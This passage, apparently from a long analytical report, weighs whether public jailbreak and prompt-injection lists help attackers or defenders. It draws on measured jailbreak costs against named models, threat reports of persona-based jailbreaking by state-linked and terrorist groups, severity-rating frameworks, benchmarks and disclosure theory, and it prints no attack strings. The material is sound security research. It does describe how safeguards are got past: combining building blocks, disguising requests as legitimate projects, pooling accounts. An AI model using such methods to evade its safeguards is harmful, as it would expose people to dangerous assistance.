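These weaknesses have become harder to exploit in at least some models. Fable 5's safeguards work in two stages, according to SC Media. The first screens the model's internal activations for signs of misuse, and the second uses a classifier. Wei and colleagues had warned that a filter less capable than the model it protects could miss harmful requests that only the larger model can interpret. Screening the larger model's activations may reduce that problem, because they come from the model that interpreted the request.

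Anthropic says successful jailbreaks take a great deal of effort to produce against its classifiers. This is a developer's description of its own product, but it is consistent with the rise from ten minutes to seven hours that Davies reported for two other models. Nasr and colleagues also see some value in filters, which can stop unsophisticated attackers but not determined ones. A weakness can therefore last for years while fewer people are able to exploit it.

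This changes what we can reasonably ask of developers. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* notes OpenAI's warning that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and argues that what matters most is how severe a breach is and how quickly the developer responds.

Even so, engineers have largely eliminated some structural weaknesses in older software. SQL injection is nearly 30 years old and peaked around 2010. David C says better defaults and methods have made it rare on websites, but only after a decade of data leaks. Buffer overflows, in which an attacker's data spills into memory that the computer treats as code, took longer to contain. Pant and colleagues estimate that it required about three decades and several kinds of defence working together.

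A change of architecture could do the same for language models. Pant and colleagues' proof does not apply to designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or to systems in which a separate program decides which tools the model may use. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a more modest change that gives instructions and data different internal representations from the start. It does not address general-purpose chatbots that would have to infer which text is an instruction, so the approach doesn't yet cover many of the products people use.

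How long a weakness lasts therefore depends heavily on its cause. A deployer willing to lose the feature could remove an assistant's access to a tool in an afternoon. Developers can narrow the gaps in safety training with each new model, though later training can reopen them. Models will probably keep receiving instructions and data in the same stream for as long as the present architecture lasts. Requests that are harmful only from some people will remain a problem for as long as developers cannot tell who is asking, however good the models become. Anthropic's draft severity scale lets assessors raise a jailbreak's rating if it exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch.

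## What a public attack list gives attackers

An attack list can still help an attacker after most of its strings have stopped working. The argument that public lists favour attackers has four premises:

1. An attacker needs only one string that works, while a defender has to stop them all.
2. Copying a string costs much less than discovering one.
3. Most deployers cannot change the model they build on, so they have to wait for the developer.
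4. An attacker can adapt a string that has stopped working.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) warn against posting a powerful jailbreak on social media, because bad actors could use it to collect dangerous information before the developer fixes the problem.

The size of the attacker's advantage is the list's uplift. One way to measure it is by cost:

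uplift = cost of a successful attack without the list − cost with the list

A public attack list's benefit to an attacker can be measured by the time, effort and money it saves, or by its reach, meaning the harmful requests that the attacker can get answered only with the list. Both measures depend on who the attacker is. A list might save a beginner weeks of work and a specialist ten minutes. It doesn't help someone who could have found the same answer in a textbook, or who has access to a model that would have answered without a jailbreak.

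### How well the premises hold

Copying an attack string saves little work if the string took five minutes to write, and the most if it came from an expensive search, such as an automated method that keeps rewriting a prompt. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) left these methods out of a large test of jailbreaks because repeating the search for every attack and every request would have cost too much. But a search can produce a short piece of text that works on many requests, and publishing that text spares other attackers the whole search.

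Whether one success is enough depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who wants a single file from an email assistant needs only one injected email to work. Someone who wants one dangerous fact keeps it even if the developer blocks the jailbreak an hour later. Longer projects are harder. If a project needs ten separate answers and a jailbreak has a 75% chance of getting each one at the first attempt, the chance of getting all ten without a refusal is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. The attacker can retry the refused requests, but each retry gives the developer another chance to notice, and a fix halfway through could end the project.

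The premise about deployers matters mainly for products built on open-weight models or old versions of hosted models, because other deployers get the developer's fixes automatically.

Professional testers also adapt public attacks. Timm and colleagues gathered techniques from research papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers, but wrote their own versions of most of them. They saw public sources as a place to find mechanisms rather than ready-made attacks, and expected exact public prompts to work less well because developers patch the ones that circulate widely.

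This supports the premise, but it also weakens the case against attack lists in particular, because a paper that describes a technique without giving any attack strings reveals the same mechanism. If the description is already public, publishing the strings saves attackers only the time it would take to write them and find a version that works.

### Five hundred old strings

Suppose an attack list contains 500 old strings, and each has a 1% chance of still working on a particular model. On average, five still work. If the strings succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

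1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

or about 99%. On these assumptions, a list that has almost entirely expired still nearly always contains something usable.

This result depends heavily on the strings failing independently, but one update can block many strings that share a technique. Suppose the list consists of ten techniques with 50 versions of each, and all the versions of a technique work or fail together. The average number of working strings is still five, but the chance that at least one works falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. An attacker would usually find no working strings and occasionally find about 50.

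Timm and colleagues make a similar correction when they estimate the cost of a jailbreak. They score the overlap between each pair of attacks from 0, for attacks with no distinctive technique in common, to 1, for attacks built from the same techniques. If all n attacks count equally, the effective number of different attacks is

N = n² / (sum of all the overlap scores)

where the sum includes each attack's overlap with itself and counts every pair in both orders. For the ten groups of 50, the overlaps add up to 10 × 50² = 25,000, so N is 250,000 / 25,000 = 10. A real list would probably fall somewhere between 10 and 500, since a repair that blocks one version of a technique may miss others.

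The attacker also has to find the string that works, and repeated requests for dangerous help can get an account banned. If each string has a 1% chance of working and the developer bans an account after 20 failed attempts, the chance of a success before the ban is about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰), even if the strings succeed or fail independently. A 99% chance would take about 460 attempts, or 23 accounts.

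That would probably deter a casual user, but organised attackers have ways to get accounts in bulk. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a group linked to China that tried to use a public script to register premium AI accounts and cancel them immediately. Another group linked to China used public tools to pool accounts from several AI companies. Pooling can also hide one user's pattern of requests from the developer's safety monitoring.

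### What it cost to break four models in July 2026

The 1% in the example is invented. Timm and colleagues measured real success rates for attacks they assembled mostly from public material. They work with FAR.AI, a non-profit led by Gleave that tests AI safeguards.

The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, which can be combined in over 100 million ways. Some carry the harmful request, and others disguise it or add pressure to comply. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500. The team then tried all 1,500 on Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

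The harmful requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity. In the first round, a combination had to work on at least four of eight requests in an area. Combinations that passed then had to work on half of 24 new requests. In the last round, the team tried the remaining combinations on all 72 requests for the area and counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75%. "Universal" here means across one area, though some combinations worked in several.

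| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert choices | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The counts are more likely too low than too high. When the team checked 600 responses by hand, its automated grader had missed 24% of the real successes and counted 2% of the failures as successes.

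The $58 and $278 are averages: what the team spent on queries divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. The team also estimated the cost for an attacker who needs only one. This attacker tries each combination on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and tests the rest on about 100 requests to make sure they are reliable. In outline,

cost = price per query × queries per combination × combinations tried × correction for near-duplicates

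For Grok 4.5, this cost is $102 in chemistry and $206 in cybersecurity. An attacker who skipped the quick first check would pay $954 in cybersecurity. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for cybersecurity, which appears to be the simple average.

The cost figure for the two strongest models is a statistical lower bound, because the team never broke them. If n attempts all fail, the true success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The team calculated the cost of a search at that maximum rate, so an attacker using this method should expect to pay at least that much and might never succeed. The team also found no universal jailbreak in biology for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

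Other methods can work where this one fails. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that someone has since found a universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks.

### What the prices imply about lists

Public material was enough to break the two weaker models cheaply. According to FAR.AI's announcement, a person could find the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes with a simple Google search. That time doesn't include assembling and testing them, which FAR.AI did with its own toolkit. Timm and colleagues caution that their cost estimates assume an attacker who has this toolkit. The estimates are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting what a particular attacker would spend.

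A published, tested jailbreak for Grok 4.5 would have saved an attacker who had the toolkit about $58 in queries. It would have saved a beginner the work of building a toolkit as well. A tested jailbreak for Fable 5 would have saved over $14,000, but none of the 1,500 combinations worked on that model, so a list of the same material would not have included one. Lists of familiar attacks are most likely to work on the models where attackers need them least. Publishing a jailbreak would help attackers most if it was new, expensive to find, and effective against a well-defended model.

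Skill made a large difference too. About 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's combinations. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. Both sets used the same building blocks, but the expert knew which ones tended to work. A beginner could get some of that knowledge from an attack list that gives each technique's success rate, but not from an unsorted collection of strings.

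An attacker who gets nowhere with one model can also try another. FAR.AI argues in its announcement that security therefore depends heavily on the weakest advanced models that attackers can reach. This strengthens the "one success" premise, because a list only has to work on one model that is capable enough for the attacker's purpose. MLCommons tested 39 models with widely shared jailbreaks, and every model scored lower under attack than on its ordinary safety rating. The attacks therefore had some effect, though a lower score doesn't mean that an attacker could get a full and accurate answer to a dangerous question.

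### Whether real attackers used public prompts

In January 2025, Google's threat analysts reported that attackers had tried publicly available jailbreak prompts on Gemini without success. The 2026 editions of their reporting describe attackers who mostly write their own. In its introduction to the February edition, Google (2026) said it had not seen the state-linked groups it tracks directly attack the most advanced models. By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen groups linked to China and North Korea try what it calls persona-driven jailbreaking. One group told Gemini to act as a security expert and invented a research project to explain why it was asking about router flaws. An attacker can make up a story like this for each new task without consulting a list.

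Google's analysts concluded in May that attackers had made no breakthrough in bypassing the core security of the most advanced models. Those models include Google's own, and the assessment covers only the misuse that Google can see, so it may miss effective jailbreaks that nobody has detected.

The May edition does include one attack string in use. PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones, uses a hard-coded prompt to give Gemini a harmless role and then have it work out where to tap on the victim's screen. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind the program. The analysts do not report that PROMPTSPY's makers copied the prompt from a public source.

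Attackers did take other things from public sources. Some experimented with a collection of over 85,000 past software flaws, packaged to help Claude analyse code. Others used the account tools described above. Google also describes an "underground jailbreak ecosystem" of illicit services such as Xanthorox. Criminals who pay for these services may find that free prompts don't meet their needs, or they may not want to do the work themselves.

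Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite attackers from the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram and Russian cybercriminals. The evidence about Boko Haram comes from a July 2026 study by Antonia Juelich at the University of Cambridge. She conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. The former members described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and other chatbots.

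HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes in-person training that foreign operatives gave members of one faction between 2023 and 2025, including a session for around 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. The trainers handed out laptops and showed commanders how to prompt and jailbreak AI models. ASIS International adds that they provided paid subscriptions. Interviewees also mentioned deceptive prompting and using multiple accounts, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Arise News' *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots To Build Bombs, Plan Attacks* describes members disguising dangerous requests as legitimate projects.

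None of these accounts mentions a public attack list. Juelich's findings suggest that knowledge of AI spreads between armed groups the same way as knowledge of weapons and drones. The trainers may have learned some of their methods from public prompts, but the accounts do not trace the methods back further than the trainers.

Some members may not have needed a jailbreak. ADF Magazine quotes one who recalled that a user could ask how to build a bomb and get a detailed answer. It also quotes Juelich's finding that users "successfully circumvented some safeguards". Both could be true, since safeguards differ between models and have changed since 2023. The accounts rely on former members' memories, which outsiders can't easily check against the chatbots' records.

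There is even less detail about the Russian case. Barton-Cooper and Gleave state that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in offensive operations, but do not describe the prompts or their origin. Of these reports, only Google's from January 2025 clearly involves public jailbreak prompts, and those attempts failed. The reports are weak evidence that public lists are harmless, because investigators seldom record where an attacker got a prompt.

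### How severity ratings treat publication

Severity ratings for jailbreaks raise the same question, because a technique may become more dangerous once anyone can look it up. Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity in July 2026, after the dispute over Fable 5. It scores discoverability, ease of weaponization, capability gain (Anthropic's term for uplift) and breadth, meaning how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the jailbreak works on. The total determines a level from 0 to 4, and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the result if they think the scores understate the risk, but they cannot lower it.

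In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a similar Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the framework scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. A jailbreak scores 0 for ease of discovery if finding it takes heavy spending on model queries, privileged access or specialised infrastructure, and 3 if anyone can look it up and use it. Kumari's *Explained* reports that the Forum will test the framework on different jailbreaks. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises people not to rely on the ratings before then.

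The company 0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for jailbreaks, leaves publication out of its score. The formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* is

score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)

where V is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, M is the share of tested models, R is the share of tested subjects, and F is the average quality of the harmful output, from 0 to 1. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with an average quality of 80%. It scores 6.95.

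Consider a technique that took specialists months to find. At first, only a trusted reporter and the developer know about it, and then someone publishes it:

| Score | While secret | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: discoverability | 0 | Full score |
| Frontier Model Forum: ease of discovery | 0 | 3 |
| 0DIN: total, using its own example | 6.95 | 6.95 |

If publication led one vendor to fix its two affected models, V would drop to 0.4 and M to 0.5, lowering the 0DIN score to 6.15. The score suits a company that wants to rank techniques by what they can do. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes it as a way to standardise how vulnerabilities are sorted and disclosed. It is less useful for judging how urgently a developer needs to respond on the day a jailbreak becomes public.

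On the other two scales, the effect of publication depends on how hard the technique was to find. Anthropic already gives the full discoverability score to a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public, so publishing it doesn't raise that score. This fits the definition of uplift, because publication saves attackers little if they could easily have found the technique themselves. Publishing a ready-to-paste string could also raise the scores for ease of weaponization or deployment.

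Both scales give little weight to publicity if the jailbreak offers attackers nothing new. In the Forum's framework, capability gain limits how high or low the overall rating can go. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that helps an attacker flood a website with traffic. Criminals can already buy that service, so the jailbreak scores zero for capability gain unless it produces a better attack than the service does.

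Publishing a software flaw can lower a jailbreak's rating. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the rating drops from severe to zero because the flaw that the jailbroken model finds has become public, although the model does the same thing in both cases. Anthropic stops scoring once capability gain is zero, even if the jailbreak itself has been widely posted.

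## What a public attack list gives defenders, and how the two sides compare

The attack strings that save attackers work also give defenders ready-made test cases, which they can run against a product or use to train a classifier. Defenders gain less from publication if a private copy would have served them just as well.

### Tests for faults that come back

Software engineers rerun old tests after every change to check whether earlier faults have returned. This is called regression testing. Jailbreaks return too, as when GPT-4's April 2024 version refused far fewer of one method's attacks than the January version had. A deployer with a stored set of those attacks could have run it on the April version, seen the drop in refusals and delayed switching. Such a failure is hard to dispute because the tester has the harmful answers on file.

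A pass is much weaker evidence, because developers can train a model on any string they can read. Suppose a model refuses all 500 strings on a list. If the strings were a random sample of attacks new to the model, the true success rate of such attacks would be below about 0.6% (3/500) with 95% confidence. If the model had been trained on those same 500 strings, the result would show only that it had learned to refuse them. This can happen without the developer intending it, since public lists can end up in the web text that models learn from.

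A fixed attack list can make a defense look more effective than it is. Chu and colleagues tested an input filter that completely stopped the fixed-template attack but did little against methods that write new prompts. The filter would have scored perfectly on a list built from the template alone.

### What MLCommons measures and what it hides

Benchmarks turn attack lists into scores that people can compare. Two early ones, JailbreakBench and HarmBench, date from 2024. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) note in *AILuminate Security* that JailbreakBench contains jailbreak strings from three attack methods, while HarmBench uses 18 techniques. Public strings let researchers repeat each other's tests, but they also let developers prepare for those tests.

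Goel and colleagues built a newer benchmark for MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of companies and academics. Version 0.5, from October 2025, starts with 1,200 prompts in 12 categories of harm. A program rewrites each prompt using known jailbreak techniques, and an automated judge labels the answers to the plain and rewritten versions. The main result is

resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain prompts − share of safe answers under attack

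Across 39 open-weight text models, the gap was about 20 percentage points (79.9% minus 60.1%). Thirty-five of them dropped at least one grade on a five-grade scale, and six of those dropped two.

On a test set with known answers, the judge marked 17.1% of the harmful responses as safe and 29.7% of the harmless ones as harmful. If it wrongly flagged harmless responses at that rate for every model, a model that answered every attack safely would still score only about 70%, so part of the gap may come from the judge's errors. MLCommons grades each model against a reference model scored by the same judge, which should cancel some of this error.

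MLCommons does not publish the attacks or name the papers it took them from. It describes the attacks privately to the owners of the systems it tested. The attacks were already widely circulated, so this secrecy does little to keep them from attackers, but it makes it harder for developers to train on this particular selection. Goel and colleagues say naming the papers would compromise the benchmark's integrity, and they plan to hide the underlying harmful prompts as well in version 1.0.

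This secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the selection was fair, and the selection greatly affects the scores. Two of the techniques lowered safety scores sharply, while another had almost no effect. The benchmark counts every technique equally, so adding weak attacks would make every model look more robust.

In February 2026, MLCommons released version 0.7, a classification of attacks with no new scores. It puts each attack in exactly one category, based on how the attack manipulates the model. MLCommons argues that informal collections of attacks make tests hard to repeat and their coverage hard to justify to auditors and regulators. With a shared classification, an auditor could ask which categories a benchmark covers without seeing any attack strings. MLCommons also wants to build attack code that outsiders can use to regenerate and check the benchmark's prompts, which will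 be hard to do while keeping the prompts secret.

Both the public and hidden versions concentrate on attacks that fit in a single message. According to *How (not) to hack AI?*, a 2025 conference talk, jailbreak research has mostly ignored attackers who work over several turns of conversation, although they are very common. A model could do well on either kind of list and still be weak against such attackers.

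### One example of each attack

Attack strings are also training data for safeguard classifiers. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, measured how many examples a developer needs. They had seen people publicly break some of the best new defences within hours of release, so they tested an approach in which the developer accepts that some attacks will succeed and focuses on blocking each one quickly.

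The team used six jailbreak strategies, such as encoding a request or escalating gradually over a conversation. They ran each strategy on 100 harmful requests, then ran a variant of it on another 100. The defences could learn from successful examples of the original strategy but not from the variant. The targets were GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, all behind an input filter from Meta.

Next, the team used a language model to turn a successful jailbreak into similar ones for other harmful requests, up to 1,000 for each strategy. They compared five ways of using this material, and retraining the filter worked best. With one real example of each strategy, retraining cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the original strategies and by 93.6% on the unseen variants. Rules that match text patterns also did well on the original strategies, but their performance dropped much more on the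 variants than retraining's did.

When the team retrained the filter on the real examples alone, it still let through about 12% of attacks, averaged over both kinds of test, compared with about 1.3% when the team used the full set of generated examples. The retrained filter blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before. However, the team drew its harmless training examples and harmless test requests from the same collection of chats, which probably made this increase look smaller.

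These results suggest that a developer needs one good example of each technique far more than a long list. Fifty rewordings of the same attack add little if a language model can write another thousand. The developer could also get the example from a private report or its own monitoring instead of a public list.

Peng and colleagues point out that attackers who know how the system responds might design attacks around it. They also warn that a quick repair is not enough if one harmful answer can do serious damage. Their benchmark did not measure how long a company takes to notice an attack, retrain a filter and check it. Anthropic's later repair of Fable 5 took about two weeks.

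Researchers did benefit from publication. Peng and colleagues ran their attacks with EasyJailbreak, a public toolkit, and used a judge that the JailbreakBench team had proposed. Without these, they would have had to build their own toolkit and judge before they could study any defence.

### When a private report is enough

Regression tests and training examples are useful to a developer even if nobody else sees them, but outsiders need access to the attacks to check the developer's claims. Without Amazon's report, for example, they can't repeat Anthropic's test of the classifier it built to block the bypass of Fable 5. An independent body can check such claims in private, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation did for Fable 5's safeguards. The public then has to trust that body and, in this case, Anthropic's account of its conclusions.

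Publication can also put pressure on a developer. Goel and colleagues note that under coordinated disclosure the company typically gets 30, 60 or 90 days to respond. After that, the finder may publish. Most of the pressure comes from this deadline, so the finder doesn't need to release a working attack string but does need to be free to say something specific in public.

Public scores might also push companies to improve their security. Goel and colleagues argue that companies with the most secure systems have little incentive to keep improving unless independent tests let them show it. No particular company could use version 0.5 to show this, because MLCommons kept the models anonymous.

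A private report also needs a recipient. Partnership on AI, an organisation that develops guidance on responsible AI, sees finding one as the main difficulty in applying coordinated disclosure to AI research. Its example is realistic fake video, where no company is responsible for fixing the flaw. Whoever finds it could warn people who work on detection, but anyone can claim to do that, and vetting them takes resources and invites accusations of gatekeeping.

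A jailbreak of a hosted model is easier to report because the developer is known. But if a technique works on many open-weight models and the products built on them, the finder has no list of deployers and no good way to tell a small company from an attacker posing as one. Publication may be the only practical way to inform these deployers.

### The dispute over prompt repositories

In November 2025, Disesdi Susanna Cox, who writes a newsletter on AI security, criticized testers who post their prompt collections in public repositories. She claimed they were endangering every client they had ever had. Miessler (2025), who also works in AI security, replied the same day in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC* (operational security).

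Cox, as quoted by Miessler, argues that nobody can patch prompt injection. Hardening a system against 50,000 prompts would still leave an almost unlimited number of variants, and an attacker can keep changing a published prompt until a version works. On this view, publishing attack prompts helps attackers and makes nobody safer.

Miessler accepts that no defence will be complete, but he thinks reducing the risk by 50–90% would still be valuable. He gives no data for that range. He also thinks serious attackers have long known how to combine and vary prompts automatically, so they learn little from public collections. He compares Cox's objection to the old one against Metasploit, a public toolkit of ready-made software exploits. He says the testers he knows never publish prompts that worked on a customer's system, though they may share the technique or its category.

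Cox's point about endless variants supports both sides of the argument. Defenders can't block every version, but attackers also have less need for a published one to start from. How much a published attack helps them depends on how hard it is to find one independently, and FAR.AI's cost estimates suggest that this difficulty differs enormously between models.

The evidence on defences is also mixed. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that learning from known prompts has some benefit, although they studied jailbreaks and Cox was writing about prompt injection. But Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences by adapting their attacks, which supports Cox's view that determined attackers will find a way through.

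Neither side has counted how many public attack strings came from client work or still succeed against a client's product. Miessler mentions research by his own AI system, in which more than 64 AI agents debated whether public attack tools help defenders more. The result was mixed but favoured defenders. Such a debate can collect arguments but provides no new evidence about attacks. Both writers have a commercial interest in how companies buy security. *AI Red Teaming Has A Subspace Solution* (Cox, 2026) advertises Cox's training course in AI threat modelling, which means looking for weaknesses in a system's design.

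The two sides may disagree less about practice than their language suggests. Publishing a string that worked on a client's product could expose that client until someone fixes the problem, and Miessler's colleagues already withhold such strings. The main disagreement is about publishing general collections, where harm to any particular client is harder to trace.

### When disclosure helps security

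Miessler's comparison with Metasploit works only if prompts are enough like software exploits. Two decades earlier, the legal scholar Peter Swire had studied the broader question of whether secrecy improves security. His *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004) contrasts the computer experts' cliché that there is no security through obscurity with the military's cliché that loose lips sink ships.

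Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises the model he proposed. It has two variables, which are how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. They give four cases:

| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Little help to attackers | Public domain | Open source |
| Much help to attackers | Military | Information sharing |

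The open-source case for disclosure rests on the assumptions that disclosure tells attackers little, improves the design of defences, and spreads those defences to other people. Swire thought that at least one of these assumptions is often false in practice. He also thought that secrecy protects a system best against a first attack. Secrecy becomes less effective when attackers can probe the same defence repeatedly with little effort, as they can with mass-market software. They can probe a hosted chatbot in the same way, although account bans make this harder.

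By Swire's criteria, disclosure helps defenders most when there are many users to inform, no way to reach only the friendly ones, and nobody with the authority to impose a defence. These conditions fit deployers well but not the developer of a hosted model, because someone who finds an attack can contact the developer directly, and the developer can update the model for everyone. A new attack that works on many products probably belongs in Swire's information-sharing case, since publishing it would help both sides a lot. An old list of attacks that most developers have already blocked is closer to his public-domain case.

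The security specialist Adam Shostack thought Swire underestimated how hard it is to judge what attackers learn from each attempt. In *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004), he warned that defenders who guess too low will make bad decisions, for instance by assuming that attackers need weeks to work something out. He added that nobody knows how efficiently attackers share information underground. Swire agreed that the estimate was difficult, but replied that if attackers need only a rough lead and can work out the rest by repeated attempts, there is less reason to keep the details secret. Miessler makes much the same argument about automated attacks.

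Swire's later work separates a company's security reasons for secrecy from its competitive ones. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* explains that a company may keep information secret to help it compete. A developer that asks a researcher not to publish a jailbreak may have both motives, and the researcher usually can't tell how much each matters.

### Why AI research may differ from software

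*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) questions whether rules from software security suit AI. In 2019, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse. Both OpenAI and its critics borrowed their arguments from debates about software flaws.

Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or getting it from each other. They then ask whether attackers could use it. A publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who have enough skill to apply it but not enough to make the discovery themselves. Publishing code or a ready-made tool lowers the skill they need, and so does publishing an attack string. A description of a technique leaves more work to the reader, which also makes it harder for defenders with little skill to use.

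On the defenders' side, Shevlane and Dafoe consider whether publication brings more people to work on a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how easily it can be spread. Software flaws usually have effective solutions that are easy to spread. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers can install it over the internet.

In 2003, a researcher explained how to derive a building's master key from a single ordinary key. He knew of no simple and fully effective remedy except replacing the master-key system. Publication could alert owners but not give them a cheap fix. Prompt injection is somewhat similar, because the weakness comes from how language models process text.

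Shevlane and Dafoe reject a defense researchers often give for publishing, that somebody else would soon have released the same result, because everyone in a field could use it to justify publishing everything. They suggest that researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

They conclude that openness probably brings smaller security benefits in AI than in computer security. They were mainly considering the misuse of AI tools, such as programs that write fake news, for which no company can issue a patch. When someone jailbreaks a hosted model, a company is responsible for the repair, so their conclusion applies less strongly.

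### What attackers did after software disclosures

Evidence from software suggests that disclosure can greatly increase the number of attacks, but also that secrecy protects people less than they might expect. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) used records from 11 million computers running Symantec security software. A zero-day attack exploits a flaw that has not been publicly disclosed. To find such attacks, they identified malicious files that exploited publicly listed flaws and checked when those files had first appeared. If a file appeared before the flaw was disclosed, attackers had been using the flaw while it was secret.

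They found 18 such flaws, disclosed between 2008 and 2011. Nobody had previously linked 11 of them to zero-day attacks. Attackers had secretly used the flaws for 19 days to 30 months, with an average of 312 days. Most of these attacks were narrow, and 15 of the flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers.

After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to about 100,000. Symantec recorded between 183 and 85,000 more malicious file variants each day. Some were probably repackaged old exploits, but Bilge and Dumitras doubt that repackaging alone explains the increase. They think other criminals were reusing exploits that had already worked. In a wider set of flaws disclosed in the same years, 42% had exploits in circulation within 30 days.

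This is strong evidence that attackers pay attention to disclosures. It doesn't show that disclosure caused more harm than it prevented, because the study had no comparison group of similar flaws that stayed secret. The daily counts measured file variants, not successful infections, and disclosure also allowed companies to distribute patches and antivirus updates. Attackers already knew about all 18 flaws, so the study provides no evidence about what happens when a researcher discloses a flaw that no attacker has found. Its data came only from Symantec customers and covered Windows software.

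Whether secrecy works depends partly on how often different people find the same flaw. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study of real zero-day flaws and exploits, calls this the collision rate and treats it as relevant to decisions about disclosing flaws or keeping them. If the chance that someone else finds a flaw is p per year, the chance that it happens within t years is

1 − (1 − p)ᵗ

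If others have a 5% chance each year of finding the same flaw, the chance over three years is about 14%. At 50% a year, it is about 88%, so withholding the flaw would keep it secret for much less time. The yearly chance probably varies widely among jailbreaks, because different people can easily arrive at the same simple framing but are less likely to repeat a compute-heavy search that produced an unusual string.

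### What carries over to language models

A hosted model is easier to repair than ordinary software in one respect, because the developer doesn't have to wait for millions of people to install a patch. Someone who finds an attack can therefore wait for the repair and publish when few users of the hosted service are still exposed to that exact attack.

However, retraining a classifier only makes one technique and its close variants less likely to work, while a good software patch removes the flaw. Even with the best defence in Peng and colleagues' study, unseen variants still succeeded at about one-sixteenth of the original rate. A jailbreak published after the repair can still give attackers something to adapt.

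Waiting helps much less with open-weight models, because the developer can't update the copies that people already have. Publication could still help companies that build products on those models. Two of the models in Peng and colleagues' study were open-weight, and so was the filter they retrained. A deployer with the necessary staff could also use a public attack string to retrain a filter, but anyone running an unfiltered copy would stay exposed.

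### Who gains from publication

The gains differ more by reader than the labels "attacker" and "defender" suggest:

| Reader | What a public attack list adds | What limits the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Attacks that nobody had reported, and outside pressure to fix them | A private report offers the same tests and training examples |
| Deployer | Tests for its own product and examples for its own filter | It needs skilled staff and usually can't change the model |
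| Researcher | Repeatable experiments and material for studying defences | Models may have trained on the strings |
| Skilled attacker | Some saved time, or a new idea if the attack is original | This reader can often find another attack without the list |
| Novice attacker | A working attack without the skill to discover one | Many strings fail on the best-defended models |

The claim that public lists help attackers more than defenders is most convincing when a list includes a new, effective string that the developer of a hosted model has not yet blocked. A private report would give the developer what it needs to fix the problem, while publication would give novices an attack they could not have found themselves. Deployers might learn something useful from publication, but few could respond before novices began using the string.

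A public attack list probably helps defenders more than attackers once developers have blocked most of the strings on it. Researchers can still use the old strings to compare defences, and deployers can use them to catch faults that return. Some attackers will find an unprotected model on which the strings still work, but such models are often easy to break without the list.

It is much less clear whether to delay publishing a new attack on open-weight models. There is no central fix to wait for, so a delay mainly gives deployers time to prepare, and many won't know they need to prepare until somebody publishes the attack. A warning could describe the weakness to them without including the attack string, but they would then have to write their own tests.

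## How a structural checklist works and what it misses

A structural checklist turns a warning about a weakness into questions that deployers can ask about their own systems. The question "Can text from an outside sender lead the assistant to open a private file without a person's approval?" is structural because an engineer can answer it from the design, it names no model version, and a "yes" points to a change to make in the system. To answer it, the engineer checks which tools the assistant has and when the software lets it use them.

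"Does GPT-4o refuse role-play jailbreaks?" is not a structural question, because it concerns one model and answering it requires running attacks. "Is the assistant secure?" isn't specific to one model, but an engineer can't answer it from the design and wouldn't know what to change if the answer were "no".

### From three conditions to the Rule of Two

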